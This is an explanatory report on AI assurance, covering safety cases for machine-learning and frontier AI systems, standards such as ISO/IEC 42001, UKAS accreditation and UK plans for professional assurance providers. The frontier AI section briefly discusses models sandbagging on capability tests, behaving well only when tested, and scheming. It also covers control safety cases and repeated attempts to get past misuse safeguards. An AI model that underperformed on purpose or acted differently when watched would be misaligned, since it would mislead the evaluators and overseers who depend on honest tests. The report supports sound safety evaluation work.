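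A reviewer then raises a defeater. The calculation behind the third sub-claim assumes that misses in the five images are independent, but somebody in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge is hard to see in all five. If the detector misses the same people in every image, taking five images does not help, and the minibus misses one person in 100. The test result and the arithmetic are correct, but the sub-claim does not follow from them.

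The company cannot easily check a rate of one in 100,000 directly, because that would take about 300,000 approaches without a miss, but it can test the defeater. Suppose it replays 2,000 recorded approaches, each with one person on the crossing, and the system misses 12 of those people, or about one in 170. The company adds a radar, which is unaffected by coat colour, and makes the minibus slow down before every crossing. It also has to rewrite the argument, because the third sub-claim now depends on the camera and the radar rarely missing the same person, which needs its own evidence.

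### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by York researchers Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a fuller method for systems like the minibus. It has six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with its own claims and evidence. If a later stage reveals a problem, the team goes back to an earlier one.

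1. Scoping. The team works out which of the whole system's safety requirements the machine-learning component must meet. A radar or an alert human driver can reduce what the camera has to achieve.
2. Safety requirements. The team translates these into terms that suit a model. "Identify pedestrians" might become "place each person within 5 pixels of their true position". There must be requirements for robustness, such as coping with different light levels, as well as for performance. Experts or simulations then check that a model meeting the requirements would really be safe.
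3. Data. The team specifies data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects three separate sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. Complete coverage is usually impossible. A system that reads 43 kinds of road sign in seven types of weather, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations. The team must therefore record the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.
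4. Model learning. Developers build several candidate models, test them, choose one and log their reasons.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the third dataset, which they have kept hidden and which should include realistic cases likely to make it fail. They can also use mathematical proof, but a proof that tiny changes to pixels do not matter says little about rain.
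6. Deployment. The team installs the model in the vehicle, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios and monitors whether its assumptions still hold. If the developers assumed daylight, the vehicle must notice dusk and respond safely.

The hidden dataset is probably the most useful safeguard in AMLAS, because developers who know the test cases can fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. But the method requires a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence for a team to produce.

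AMLAS also assumes that someone else has decided how much risk is acceptable and has set the right safety requirements for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples, so it does not transfer easily to a general-purpose model with no fixed task.

### The Turing platform: fairness and explainability

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with York to extend assurance cases beyond safety. Their Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform is a free, open-source tool for building a case around a goal such as fairness or explainability. A user writes the goal, breaks it into claims about properties of the system or project, and links each claim to evidence. Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* says a case needs both claims and evidence because the evidence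 supports the claims and the claims explain what the evidence is meant to show.

Burr and colleagues illustrate the structure with the goal "the AI system is explainable". They support it with three claims:

- Trained professionals can explain how the system operates. The evidence is a survey from a user study.
- The model is interpretable by design. The evidence is a description of the model.
- The features it uses mean something to people in the field. The evidence is a description of the features.

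Burr and colleagues call this a toy example, and it shows how easily a case that looks complete can fall short. Professionals may say in a survey that they understand a system and still fail to predict what it will do. None of the three claims addresses patients who want to know the reason for a decision. A hospital could repair the case by adding a claim about patients and replacing the survey with a test of whether staff can spot the system's mistakes.

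This problem is worse for ethical goals than for safety. Engineers can often agree on what counts as a collision, but people disagree about what counts as fair, so whoever writes a case can define fairness as whatever the system already achieves. The platform makes that choice visible, which helps only if somebody affected by the system can challenge it. Burr and colleagues want stakeholders and affected users to be able to do so. They also apply the method to fairness in two health projects, including a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure.

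### Arguing that an advanced model lacks a dangerous capability

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began work on safety cases in 2024. That August, it argued that capability tests were enough to rule out some of the worst harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models were too weak to cause them. It said safety cases for stronger models would need other arguments.

AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, then published a template for the simpler kind of argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model would not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards, because it is not capable enough to help attackers much. The argument has four main steps:

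1. The developer divides cyberattacks into known and novel kinds. For the known kinds, it lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person with technical skills but no security expertise who attacks critical national infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
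2. It chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that call for similar skills, and sets a threshold. With the model's help, the non-expert should not do as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity.
3. It measures performance in several ways, for example by having people use the model and by letting the model work alone.
4. It shows that the testers tried hard enough. A low score could mean that they gave the model poor instructions or tools, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

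Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several ways this could fail. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. The list of risk models may have gaps because governments keep some attack methods secret. The threshold is also hard to set because there is little reliable data on how much a model helps real people.

The weakest part concerns novel attacks, because developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined. The template relies on monitoring after release and on plans for revising the case and for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note that harm might come faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues object that the template places evidence directly under the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. The gap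 matters because monitoring cannot show that the risk is absent, even if it shows that a developer would notice a new kind of attack.

### When the model does have the capability

A developer can no longer use the inability argument once a model crosses the threshold. Its top claim may still be that the risk is acceptable, but nearly all the argument and evidence supporting that claim has to change. This was already a practical concern in 2025, when *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* reported that Anthropic had activated a stricter level of safeguards for its latest model.

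A developer can argue that a model's safeguards prevent it from doing serious harm. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a control safety case and distinguishes it from an inability case. A control safety case needs evidence of how often the safeguards fail, how much effort it takes to get past them and how quickly the developer responds.

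Safeguards that block most harmful attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If they block 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs evidence that it would notice and stop that person long before the 200th attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* tries to estimate real-world risk from the results of attacks by hired testers. Its argument covers models that people use through a developer's own service. A developer that releases a model for download cannot monitor every copy or take them all back.

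The other option is to argue that the model could do harm but reliably will not. This is harder to support, because a capable model might behave well only when it detects a test. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research that reduced scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. They treat this work as an implicit argument that risk has fallen. A full safety case would also have to explain why the remaining scheming is tolerable and address whether the tests resemble real use.

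Developers have published plans and test results more readily than complete arguments. According to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, they had released more than 11 safety frameworks by February 2025. These documents set out the main risks and how the company will handle them. Anthropic published sketches of parts of a safety case in 2024, and Google DeepMind's 2025 paper describes the components of one, but neither is a finished case for a released model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires a case to show that the system is safe enough. Showing that the developer used the best available tests is not sufficient, because those tests may still be inadequate.

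Feakins and colleagues think that most of this work starts too late. They write that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its hazards throughout its design, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training and to cover decisions such as which data to leave out. This is good advice, and following it costs less than retraining a model. But AI developers have to rely more on tests of the finished product than aircraft engineers do, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, while nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data will affect a large model.

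Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how much risk to accept. They suggest the standard from British safety law that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They offer this as a way to handle a tiny chance of human extinction, a harm that might seem infinitely severe. But if the harm were infinite, no cost would be grossly disproportionate, and the principle would never permit a release.

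### The Nimrod and the bias towards a safe conclusion

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

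The safety case was one of several causes of the fire. In a speech (Judiciary UK, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*), Haddon-Cave also listed a history of fuel leaks, an ageing aircraft, heavier use and budget cuts. But the safety case gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards. An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no disaster could easily make the same mistake.

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, argues that the method itself encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Whoever writes a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and also chooses the evidence. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. Peter Ladkin, a professor based in Germany,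 challenged Leveson's argument in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), by asking why, if the bias is so serious, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from it. The question is fair, but it is a weak defence of safety cases because those engineers work with detailed technical rules that leave them less freedom to choose what to prove.

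A better reply is to make people look for defeaters. The search needs discipline, because an author can pick easy objections and dismiss them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search can suffer from confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of each doubt's rationale, assumptions and potential impact, so that a reviewer can see why somebody dismissed it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the top claim as unsupported until the team has dealt with every defeater. The team may still accept a defeater as a "residual doubt", but for an advanced model the developer alone should not have the authority to do so.

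### Putting a number on confidence

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and suggest that later work could attach probabilities. Doing so would expose some weak arguments. For example, if a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

It is hard to find probabilities and a formula that deserve trust. Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, examined 12 proposed techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They tried to reproduce each published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12, and only two of the techniques had been published with any empirical assessment. A simple average, for example, would give 90% confidence in a vehicle's safety if an engineer were certain that nine claims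 about it were true and that the tenth, "the brakes work", was false.

Newer techniques are designed to be less brittle. *Certus* (2025) describes a language in which an author can express confidence as a vague range, such as "low", and include defeaters. This avoids false precision, but the range still depends on the author's judgement. An assessor would learn more from a list of the three claims the author is least sure of than from a single overall percentage.

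### Whether safety cases reduce harm

There is little evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who work on them at York, admit that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". Most of it consists of literature reviews, interviews with people who use the method, and accounts of individual projects. Safety cases also cost money that a company could otherwise spend on more testing or a better design.

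They reply that the same is true of most safety work, because serious accidents are rare and no company will build the same system twice for an experiment. They also reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only ever write the case at the end. In their view, researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed compliance rules, and in which settings. This is reasonable, but it means AI developers and governments are adopting the method largely because of its reputation in other industries.

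Burr and colleagues summarise a study of healthcare teams that tried safety cases. The teams gained a broader view of risk and new ways to think about managing it, but they lacked time and skills, and the quality of the cases varied. Some findings could also be unwelcome to senior leaders who might be liable for them. The study did not establish that fewer patients came to harm.

Researchers could answer a narrower question with a fairly simple experiment. They could plant known flaws in the evidence for an AI system, give half of a group of assessors the evidence alone and the other half the same evidence within a safety case, and count how many flaws each half finds. If the assessors with the safety case found fewer, the result would support Leveson's criticism.

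## Standards, certification and accreditation

Two companies that write assurance cases for similar products can choose different claims and evidence, which makes the cases hard to compare. A standard sets the requirements in advance, so certifiers can judge every company by the same ones. In AI, standards and certification are much more advanced for how a company manages its work than for how well the systems it sells perform.

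### Who writes the standards

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO, SC 42 dates from 2017 and has an American secretariat. In December 2020, ISO counted 6 published standards from the committee and another 22 in development. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* later listed 45 published standards. According to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 covers basic terms, data, trustworthiness and uses of AI, and advises other committees whose subjects now involve AI.

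The members are countries, each represented by its national standards body. BSI, which represents Britain, brings together volunteers from companies, universities and government to comment on drafts and agree on a British position. A new standard starts as a proposal, goes through working drafts inside the committee, and then becomes a public draft on which the national bodies vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

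Votes in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 are rarely close. The committee passed 34 resolutions at its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, most of them unanimously, according to its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). But this is little evidence of what people who were absent think. In 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating countries and 16 observers, so most countries had no vote. Within each country, the experts usually depend on an employer to pay for their time. A large AI developer or consultancy can afford to lend somebody for three years, while a small firm or a patients' group usually cannot. A company that makes X-ray software is therefore more likely to influence a standard than the patients whose X-rays the software reads.

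The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also work through national members, including BSI. Their joint AI committee is best known for drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. ETSI, the European body for telecommunications and digital technology, admits companies and government departments directly, which makes it easier for a government to propose its own text.

To widen participation, the AI Standards Hub offers people who have never sat on a standards committee training, events and a searchable database of standards. It also supports research that might lead to new standards, including the life cycle by Levene and colleagues, which NPL intended as early groundwork for standards on developing AI systems. The training helps people who don't know how committees work, but it doesn't fund their salaries during three years of participation.

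### Standards for management, process, measurement and products

A vendor's brochure may say only that a product "meets international AI standards". The hospital should ask which ones, because they answer different questions.

| Kind of standard | What it governs | Example | What the hospital learns if the vendor follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | How an organisation directs its AI work | ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor has policies, named responsibilities and regular reviews |
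| Process | How people carry out a particular activity | ETSI's AI security standard | The vendor took certain steps to protect the software |
| Measurement | How to measure a property | ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias | The vendor used recognised methods to look for unfair differences |
| Product | What a product must be or do | A hypothetical rule that X-ray software must find at least 90% of cancers | This software reached the required level |

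A hospital choosing X-ray software would benefit most from a product standard, but product standards are the hardest kind to write for AI. A committee can set a maximum temperature for a kettle's handle because kettles do much the same job everywhere. To set a minimum detection rate for X-ray software, it would have to specify the patients, the scanners and the stage of disease. A general-purpose model has no single task for which to set a minimum.

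### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation directs its work on AI. The X-ray vendor would have to do the following:

1. Define the context. The vendor states whether it develops, provides or uses AI, who has an interest in its work, and which products and activities the management system covers.
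2. Commit its leaders. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it.
3. Plan. The vendor assesses its risks, decides how to treat them, and assesses how its software could affect individuals and society. It then compares its plans with 38 controls in an annex, on matters such as data quality, records of system design and information for users. It can leave out a control if it justifies the decision.
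4. Provide support. The vendor supplies money, equipment and competent staff, and keeps its documents under control.
5. Operate. It carries out the plans, and repeats the assessments at set intervals and after significant changes.
6. Evaluate and improve. It monitors the results, audits itself, has senior managers review the findings, and corrects what went wrong.

Certification involves a lot of documentation. The checklist in SIS Certifications' *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024) lists seven documents before the clause on leadership, including one on interested parties and another on their needs and expectations. British Assessment Bureau, another certifier, tells clients that its auditors look at how they manage AI risks, who is responsible, whether leaders understand the subject, and what records they keep.

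### What a certificate says about one system

ISO/IEC 42001 lets vendors choose their own objectives, so it sets no minimum detection rate for X-ray software and no maximum difference in performance between patient groups. A vendor that aims to find 67% of cancers could still be certified if it documents its reasons, measures its results and acts when it misses its target. Auditors also check only a sample of records, which may not include those for the product a hospital wants.

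The stated scope of a certificate can further limit what it covers. LRQA (2025), a certification company, approved the AI management system of ANS Group, a technology firm in Manchester, for ANS's role as an AI user. Anyone assessing any AI that ANS had developed itself would need other evidence. On the certificate, LRQA also disclaims liability to people who rely on it without a contract with LRQA. A hospital that bought faulty software relying on such a certificate would probably struggle to recover its losses from the certifier.

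A management certificate is still useful because a vendor that tracks its training data, software versions and complaints can answer a hospital's questions about them and is more likely to notice when performance falls. Updates are also less likely to make the certificate out of date than a test report, because the certificate covers the procedure for making them. Comparing failure rates at certified and uncertified vendors would show how large these benefits are. Until then, a hospital should treat the certificate as a reason to expect good records, and ask to see the records for its product.

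### The standards on bias and security

ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021, describes how bias can enter a system through people's assumptions, data and engineering choices, and sets out several fairness metrics and ways to respond to bias. It is a technical report (TR), which informs readers but contains no requirements. DSIT suggested in its 2025 roadmap that a future certification against TR 24027 could build trust. Such a certification would first need requirements, including which fairness metric to use and how large a gap between groups to allow. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification from 2024, gives more detail on reducing bias in models that classify cases or predict quantities, but it does not specify an acceptable gap either.

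The security standard, EN 304 223, began as a voluntary UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which DSIT published in January 2025. ETSI based a technical specification on it a few months later, and then a full European Standard around the start of 2026. The standard has 13 principles, covering AI systems from design to disposal. The X-ray vendor would have to consider attacks specific to AI, such as someone inserting false images into the training data. It would also have to track its models and datasets, control who can change them, test the software before release, monitor it in use and dispose of old models safely.

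Unlike TR 24027, this document contains requirements, so an assessor can check whether a vendor meets them. But most of them only require the vendor to take a step and do not specify how difficult the finished system must be to attack. A vendor could assess every threat on its list and still ship software that a determined attacker can fool. The standard is most useful to a buyer who also asks for the security test results.

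### The chain behind one certificate

Suppose the X-ray vendor asks BSI to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's auditors first read the vendor's documents, then interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people follow the documents. Somebody at BSI who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

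UKAS checks BSI's work as a certifier. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains that it applies two standards: ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the competence, impartiality and consistency of bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifying AI management systems. UKAS assessors examine the certifier's procedures and watch its auditors at work.

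ISO/IEC 42006 was published on 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), more than 18 months after the standard it supports. It is meant to ensure that accreditation bodies in every country judge certifiers' technical competence in the same way, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, written while the committee was still drafting the standard. India's accreditation board, NABCB, already uses it to assess certifiers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form that incorporates the standard's requirements, with a column for the certifier to complete and space for the assessors' observations.

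UKAS publishes what each certifier may do. For quality management, BSI's entry in UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) lists 38 industries and excludes the production of nuclear power. The entry for AI lists no industries, only four roles a client might have: developer, provider, user and producer. The hospital therefore cannot tell from it whether BSI's AI auditors know anything about medicine. It could reasonably ask the vendor who carried out the audit and what their background was.

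The government appoints UKAS through a memorandum of understanding with the business department, but UKAS operates independently. UKAS also belongs to a recognition arrangement under the Global Accreditation Cooperation, and assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies periodically evaluate it as a condition of membership. PECB (2026), a certifier of professionals, notes that certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies are recognised abroad because of this arrangement.

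### UKAS's pilot and the certifiers it has accredited

UKAS ran a pilot before offering accreditation routinely. BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reported that six certification bodies had applied by July 2024. At that time, UKAS was still working out what its assessors needed to know. In September 2025, UKAS named seven bodies nearing the end of the process and said that 12 more were in progress. It was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

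BSI was the first body to receive accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS, which it announced on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). The American accreditation board, ANAB, had accredited the Swiss company SGS seven months earlier, according to SGS's *New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), although a headline dated 27 January 2026 on BMTA's *AI* news page calls BSI's accreditation the world's first.

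At least four more of the seven have followed:

- TUV UK: its parent, TÜV NORD, received the British accreditation and a Dutch one at a ceremony on 30 January 2026.
- ISOQAR: the trade magazine report Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management* (2026) appeared on 9 March.
- LRQA: LRQA has announced that it can now offer accredited certificates, both to new clients and to those already working with the standard.
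- NQA: the schedule that UKAS (2026) issued on 30 October includes ISO/IEC 42001.

UKAS has since closed the pilot and now handles new applications through its ordinary operations. In August 2026 it accredited PECB to certify individuals who audit or set up AI management systems. A year earlier, DSIT had found that none of the existing certifications in AI assurance skills were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. PECB's certificate shows that a person knows how to work with ISO/IEC 42001, which is a different skill from testing a model.

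Certifiers began issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before the standard and the extra requirements for auditors were final. SGS (2023) issued one against the final draft in October 2023, two months before the standard was published. That did little harm, since final drafts rarely change much. It was more serious that companies sold certificates for a year and a half before the requirements for auditors were agreed. Brookcourt Solutions, a British cybersecurity company, received its certificate in June 2025, when only foreign accreditation was available. It was issued under ANAB accreditation, according to SGS's *Brookcourt Solutions Receives One of the UK’s First ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management* (2025). Other certificates were unaccredited. Buyers should check a certificate's date and look for an accreditation body's mark, and can use UKAS's CertCheck service to find accredited certifiers.

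### BSI's tests of algorithms and datasets

BSI also sells an Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, in which it assesses a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended. DSIT reports that BSI bases the work on technical standards so that another assessor could repeat it, and that it uses ISO/IEC TR 24027 to standardise how it measures bias.

A BSI assessment of whether the software works as intended would be more informative for the hospital than a certificate for the vendor's management. BSI could, for instance, check whether the training images came from enough makes of scanner, or calculate detection rates for women and men on images the vendor had never seen. The result would still depend on what the vendor intends. If the software is meant for clear images of adults, BSI could confirm that it works on those, but the hospital would not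 know how it performs on children or blurred images. The hospital should therefore read the vendor's statement of intent before BSI's conclusion.

UKAS has accredited BSI to certify management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. That accreditation does not cover this testing, so buyers should not assume that it makes the testing equally credible. DSIT describes the testing service but gives no results, such as how often BSI found a serious fault or what clients did about it.

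### The case for certification and the objections

Without certificates, a hospital with ten possible suppliers would have to send each of them a long questionnaire and judge the answers. Certification against a common standard does some of this work once, for every customer. A certificate gives no score, however, so it allows only a crude comparison. It separates vendors that meet the requirements from those that have not shown they do, but the hospital still needs test results to compare the certified ones.

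DSIT also expects certification and accreditation based on global standards to help British firms sell abroad. The recognition arrangement makes this plausible, but certifiers' behaviour suggests that it does not work perfectly. TÜV NORD obtained accreditation in two countries at once, and BSI added an American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). Certifiers would have little reason to hold several accreditations if one were equally good everywhere. Customers probably prefer a national mark they know, so a British firm that plans to export should ask its foreign customers which marks they accept before it chooses a certifier.

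The cost of certification is a burden mainly for small firms. If certification cost £20,000 in fees and staff time, it would take 4% of the revenue of a firm with annual sales of £500,000, but 0.04% for one with sales of £50 million. A rule that public bodies may buy only from certified vendors could therefore exclude good small suppliers. DSIT raised cost and delay as objections to certifying assurance processes, such as a firm's method for a bias audit. It cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. According to the survey, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out of the scheme because of the price.

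A delay of that length matters most for a product certificate, which, like an audit report, goes out of date when the vendor updates its model. A management standard avoids this problem by leaving the details to the organisation, but it therefore provides little information about any particular system. Committees could write specific, durable requirements for some matters, such as how to report a detection rate and its margin of error, because such matters do not change with each new model.

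DSIT also warned that certification can imply a consensus that does not exist. For example, the main fairness metrics usually conflict, so a certificate for "fairness" would have to favour one of them, and a patient who saw the mark would not know which. For properties like this, it would be better to standardise the measurement first, require vendors to publish the figures, and leave the pass mark to a regulator or buyer who can defend it for a particular use. DSIT started with the skills of individual assessors instead, because of objections like these and the immaturity of the market.

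### BSI as standards body and seller

BSI represents the UK on the committees that write AI standards, and it also earns money by certifying companies against them. It earns more when a standard is easy to certify against and when many companies feel they need the certificate. A standard that required expensive tests of each product might protect patients better but attract fewer customers.

BSI has some safeguards against this conflict. Its certification business is a separate company, BSI Assurance UK, and UKAS assesses that company's impartiality. Committees of outside experts draft the standards, and BSI has one national vote among dozens at ISO. BSI operates under a royal charter and has no shareholders. Rivals such as LRQA and NQA certify against the same standards, so BSI has no monopoly on the business that a new standard creates.

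These measures mostly protect individual certificates. UKAS can detect a BSI auditor who goes easy on a client, but its assessment of the certification business does not cover which standards BSI promotes or neglects. BSI also has influence as a source of advice. When it announced its UKAS accreditation, it warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors and reported that 26% of business leaders in its own survey said they were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. The warning may well be right, but it came from a company that sells accredited certificates. BSI could ease suspicion about its motives with little effort by publishing who sits on its AI committees, who employs them, and how much it earns from certifying against each standard those committees help to write.

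## The government's plan for independent assurance providers

UKAS checks the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but Britain has no comparable check on most of the other companies that test, audit or advise on AI. If the X-ray vendor shows the hospital a favourable report from an outside assessor, the hospital cannot easily find out whether the assessor was competent, used sound methods or saw enough of the software. DSIT's September 2025 roadmap set out how the government would deal with this. The plan covers only the assessors and excludes the certification of AI products.

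### Four barriers

DSIT named four barriers to a trusted market in third-party assurance:

- Quality: buyers cannot tell which services are good. The technical standards are unfinished, so it is unclear what to expect of an assessor.
- Skills: providers, especially small ones, struggle to recruit people who know enough about machine learning, law, governance and standards.
- Access to information: clients often withhold the data, documents or access to the model that an assessor needs.
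- Innovation: more capable AI requires new methods of assessment, but companies have little incentive to invest in them, and developers and assessors have few places to do research together.

DSIT's evidence on skills and access comes largely from providers, who are well placed to know about both. Its evidence on quality is weaker. It cites the World Privacy Forum's finding that 38% of the governance tools in its sample had unsuitable measures, but those tools came mostly from governments and international bodies, so the finding is weak evidence about what British companies sell. DSIT's successors could learn more from a fairly inexpensive experiment in which they give ten providers the same system with known faults and count how many each one finds.

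### People, processes or firms

DSIT considered three ways to check the quality of assessors.

| What a scheme would check | What the hospital would learn | DSIT's main reservations |
|---|---|---|
| The person, through professional certification or registration | The individual who tested the X-ray software has the necessary skills | It depends on training that is still patchy, and the limits of the profession are hard to define |
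| The process, through certification of a method such as performance testing | The assessor's method follows a recognised standard | It is slow and costly, assessors combine methods differently for each client, and best practice is still changing |
| The firm, through accreditation | The company is competent, impartial and consistent | Services vary widely, and there are few standards to assess firms against |

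DSIT chose to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two approaches to deliver their full benefits. It also expected recognised qualifications to help good firms win customers and attract recruits. It thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, so the plan begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

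DSIT has a good reason not to certify processes yet, because best practice is unsettled. But the same problem affects professional exams, since examiners need to know what good practice is before they can test people on it. A profession does cope better with change, because people can learn new methods while a certified process stays fixed until somebody revises the certificate. A code of ethics can also impose duties that don't depend on the method, such as disclosing what a test left out. However, a qualified assessor still works for a firm that the vendor pays, and a manager who wants repeat business can overrule an honest employee. Britain regulates audit firms as well as individual accountants for this kind of reason, and it will probably need to do the same for AI assurance.

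As evidence of growing demand for professionalisation, DSIT cited BCS's call for assurance professionals to register and another group's certifications for data scientists. Both groups are potential suppliers of qualifications, so a survey of hospitals and banks would have been better evidence that buyers want them. BCS campaigns for the government to require AI practitioners to register professionally, and reported that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". It now leads the work on the new profession. BCS has relevant experience, but it could gain members and fees from the result, so somebody else should decide whether registration becomes compulsory.

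DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute also researched what AI auditors need to know. They found that people who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, people who test systems need deeper technical knowledge, and both must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. Providers mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Someone excellent at reviewing policies may be unable to design a trial on X-rays. A register should therefore list each person's specialism, since a single professional title could mislead the hospital.

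### The cyber security precedent

DSIT's model for the new profession is the UK Cyber Security Council, which was created to deal with similar problems, including the lack of common professional standards. The Council wrote a standard for judging people's competence and commitment, and defined specialisms within cyber security. Employers can use these to work out what makes a good professional and which kind they need.

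The precedent suggests that a professional body can agree on such a framework in a technical field, but it doesn't show that the framework improves anyone's work. DSIT doesn't report how many people have registered, how often buyers ask for registration, or how the weaknesses that registered testers find compare with those that unregistered testers find.

Competence is also easier to recognise in cyber security. If criminals break into a network a month after a tester declares it secure, the client learns that the tester may have missed something. But if an auditor wrongly clears a recruitment tool of bias, the rejected applicants may never find out. An AI register would therefore have to rely more on checking samples of its members' work, which costs more than an exam and a signed code.

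### What an assessor needs to see

Even a highly qualified assessor can assess little from marketing material alone. DSIT lists five kinds of information an assessor may need, and the table applies them to the X-ray software.

| What the assessor sees | What this makes it possible to check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on management and governance | Whether a named person is responsible for safety | Whether the software works |
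| Requirements that set the limits of its use | Whether the hospital's plans fall within those limits | Whether the software meets the requirements |
| Records of monitoring, updates and repairs | How the vendor dealt with past faults | Faults that nobody recorded |
| Inputs, such as training images, and outputs | Whether test images leaked into the training set, and how often the software errs | Why it makes particular errors |
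| The algorithm and the model's parameters | Which features of an image the model responds to | How radiologists will use the results |

DSIT describes a range of access for assessors, from minimal (the relevant documents) to "white box" (the inner workings of the system). Access should depend on the claim being assessed. An assessor checking whether the vendor has a complaints procedure does not need the model, and handing over a copy would create a security risk. The report should state what the assessor saw, because "independently assessed" could describe a brief review of a policy document.

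Some companies withhold information to protect trade secrets or finish a product quickly, and some because they do not realise how risky their system is. Others fear giving away too much, or never kept good records. DSIT proposed three remedies, which address different causes.

Where the obstacle is secrecy, an assessor could test the system inside a secure environment. The AI developer Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, have piloted secure enclaves for this purpose. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. The hospital's assessor could run 1,000 X-rays through the vendor's model without getting a copy of the model or showing the vendor the images, though the vendor would still have to agree to the test.

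Transparency standards could specify in advance what developers must disclose. DSIT gives the example of IEEE 7001, a standard from an international association of engineers. DSIT says that IEEE 7001 requires all government-funded AI systems to meet appropriate transparency standards, but a technical standard cannot impose that duty unless a government writes it into its grants and contracts.

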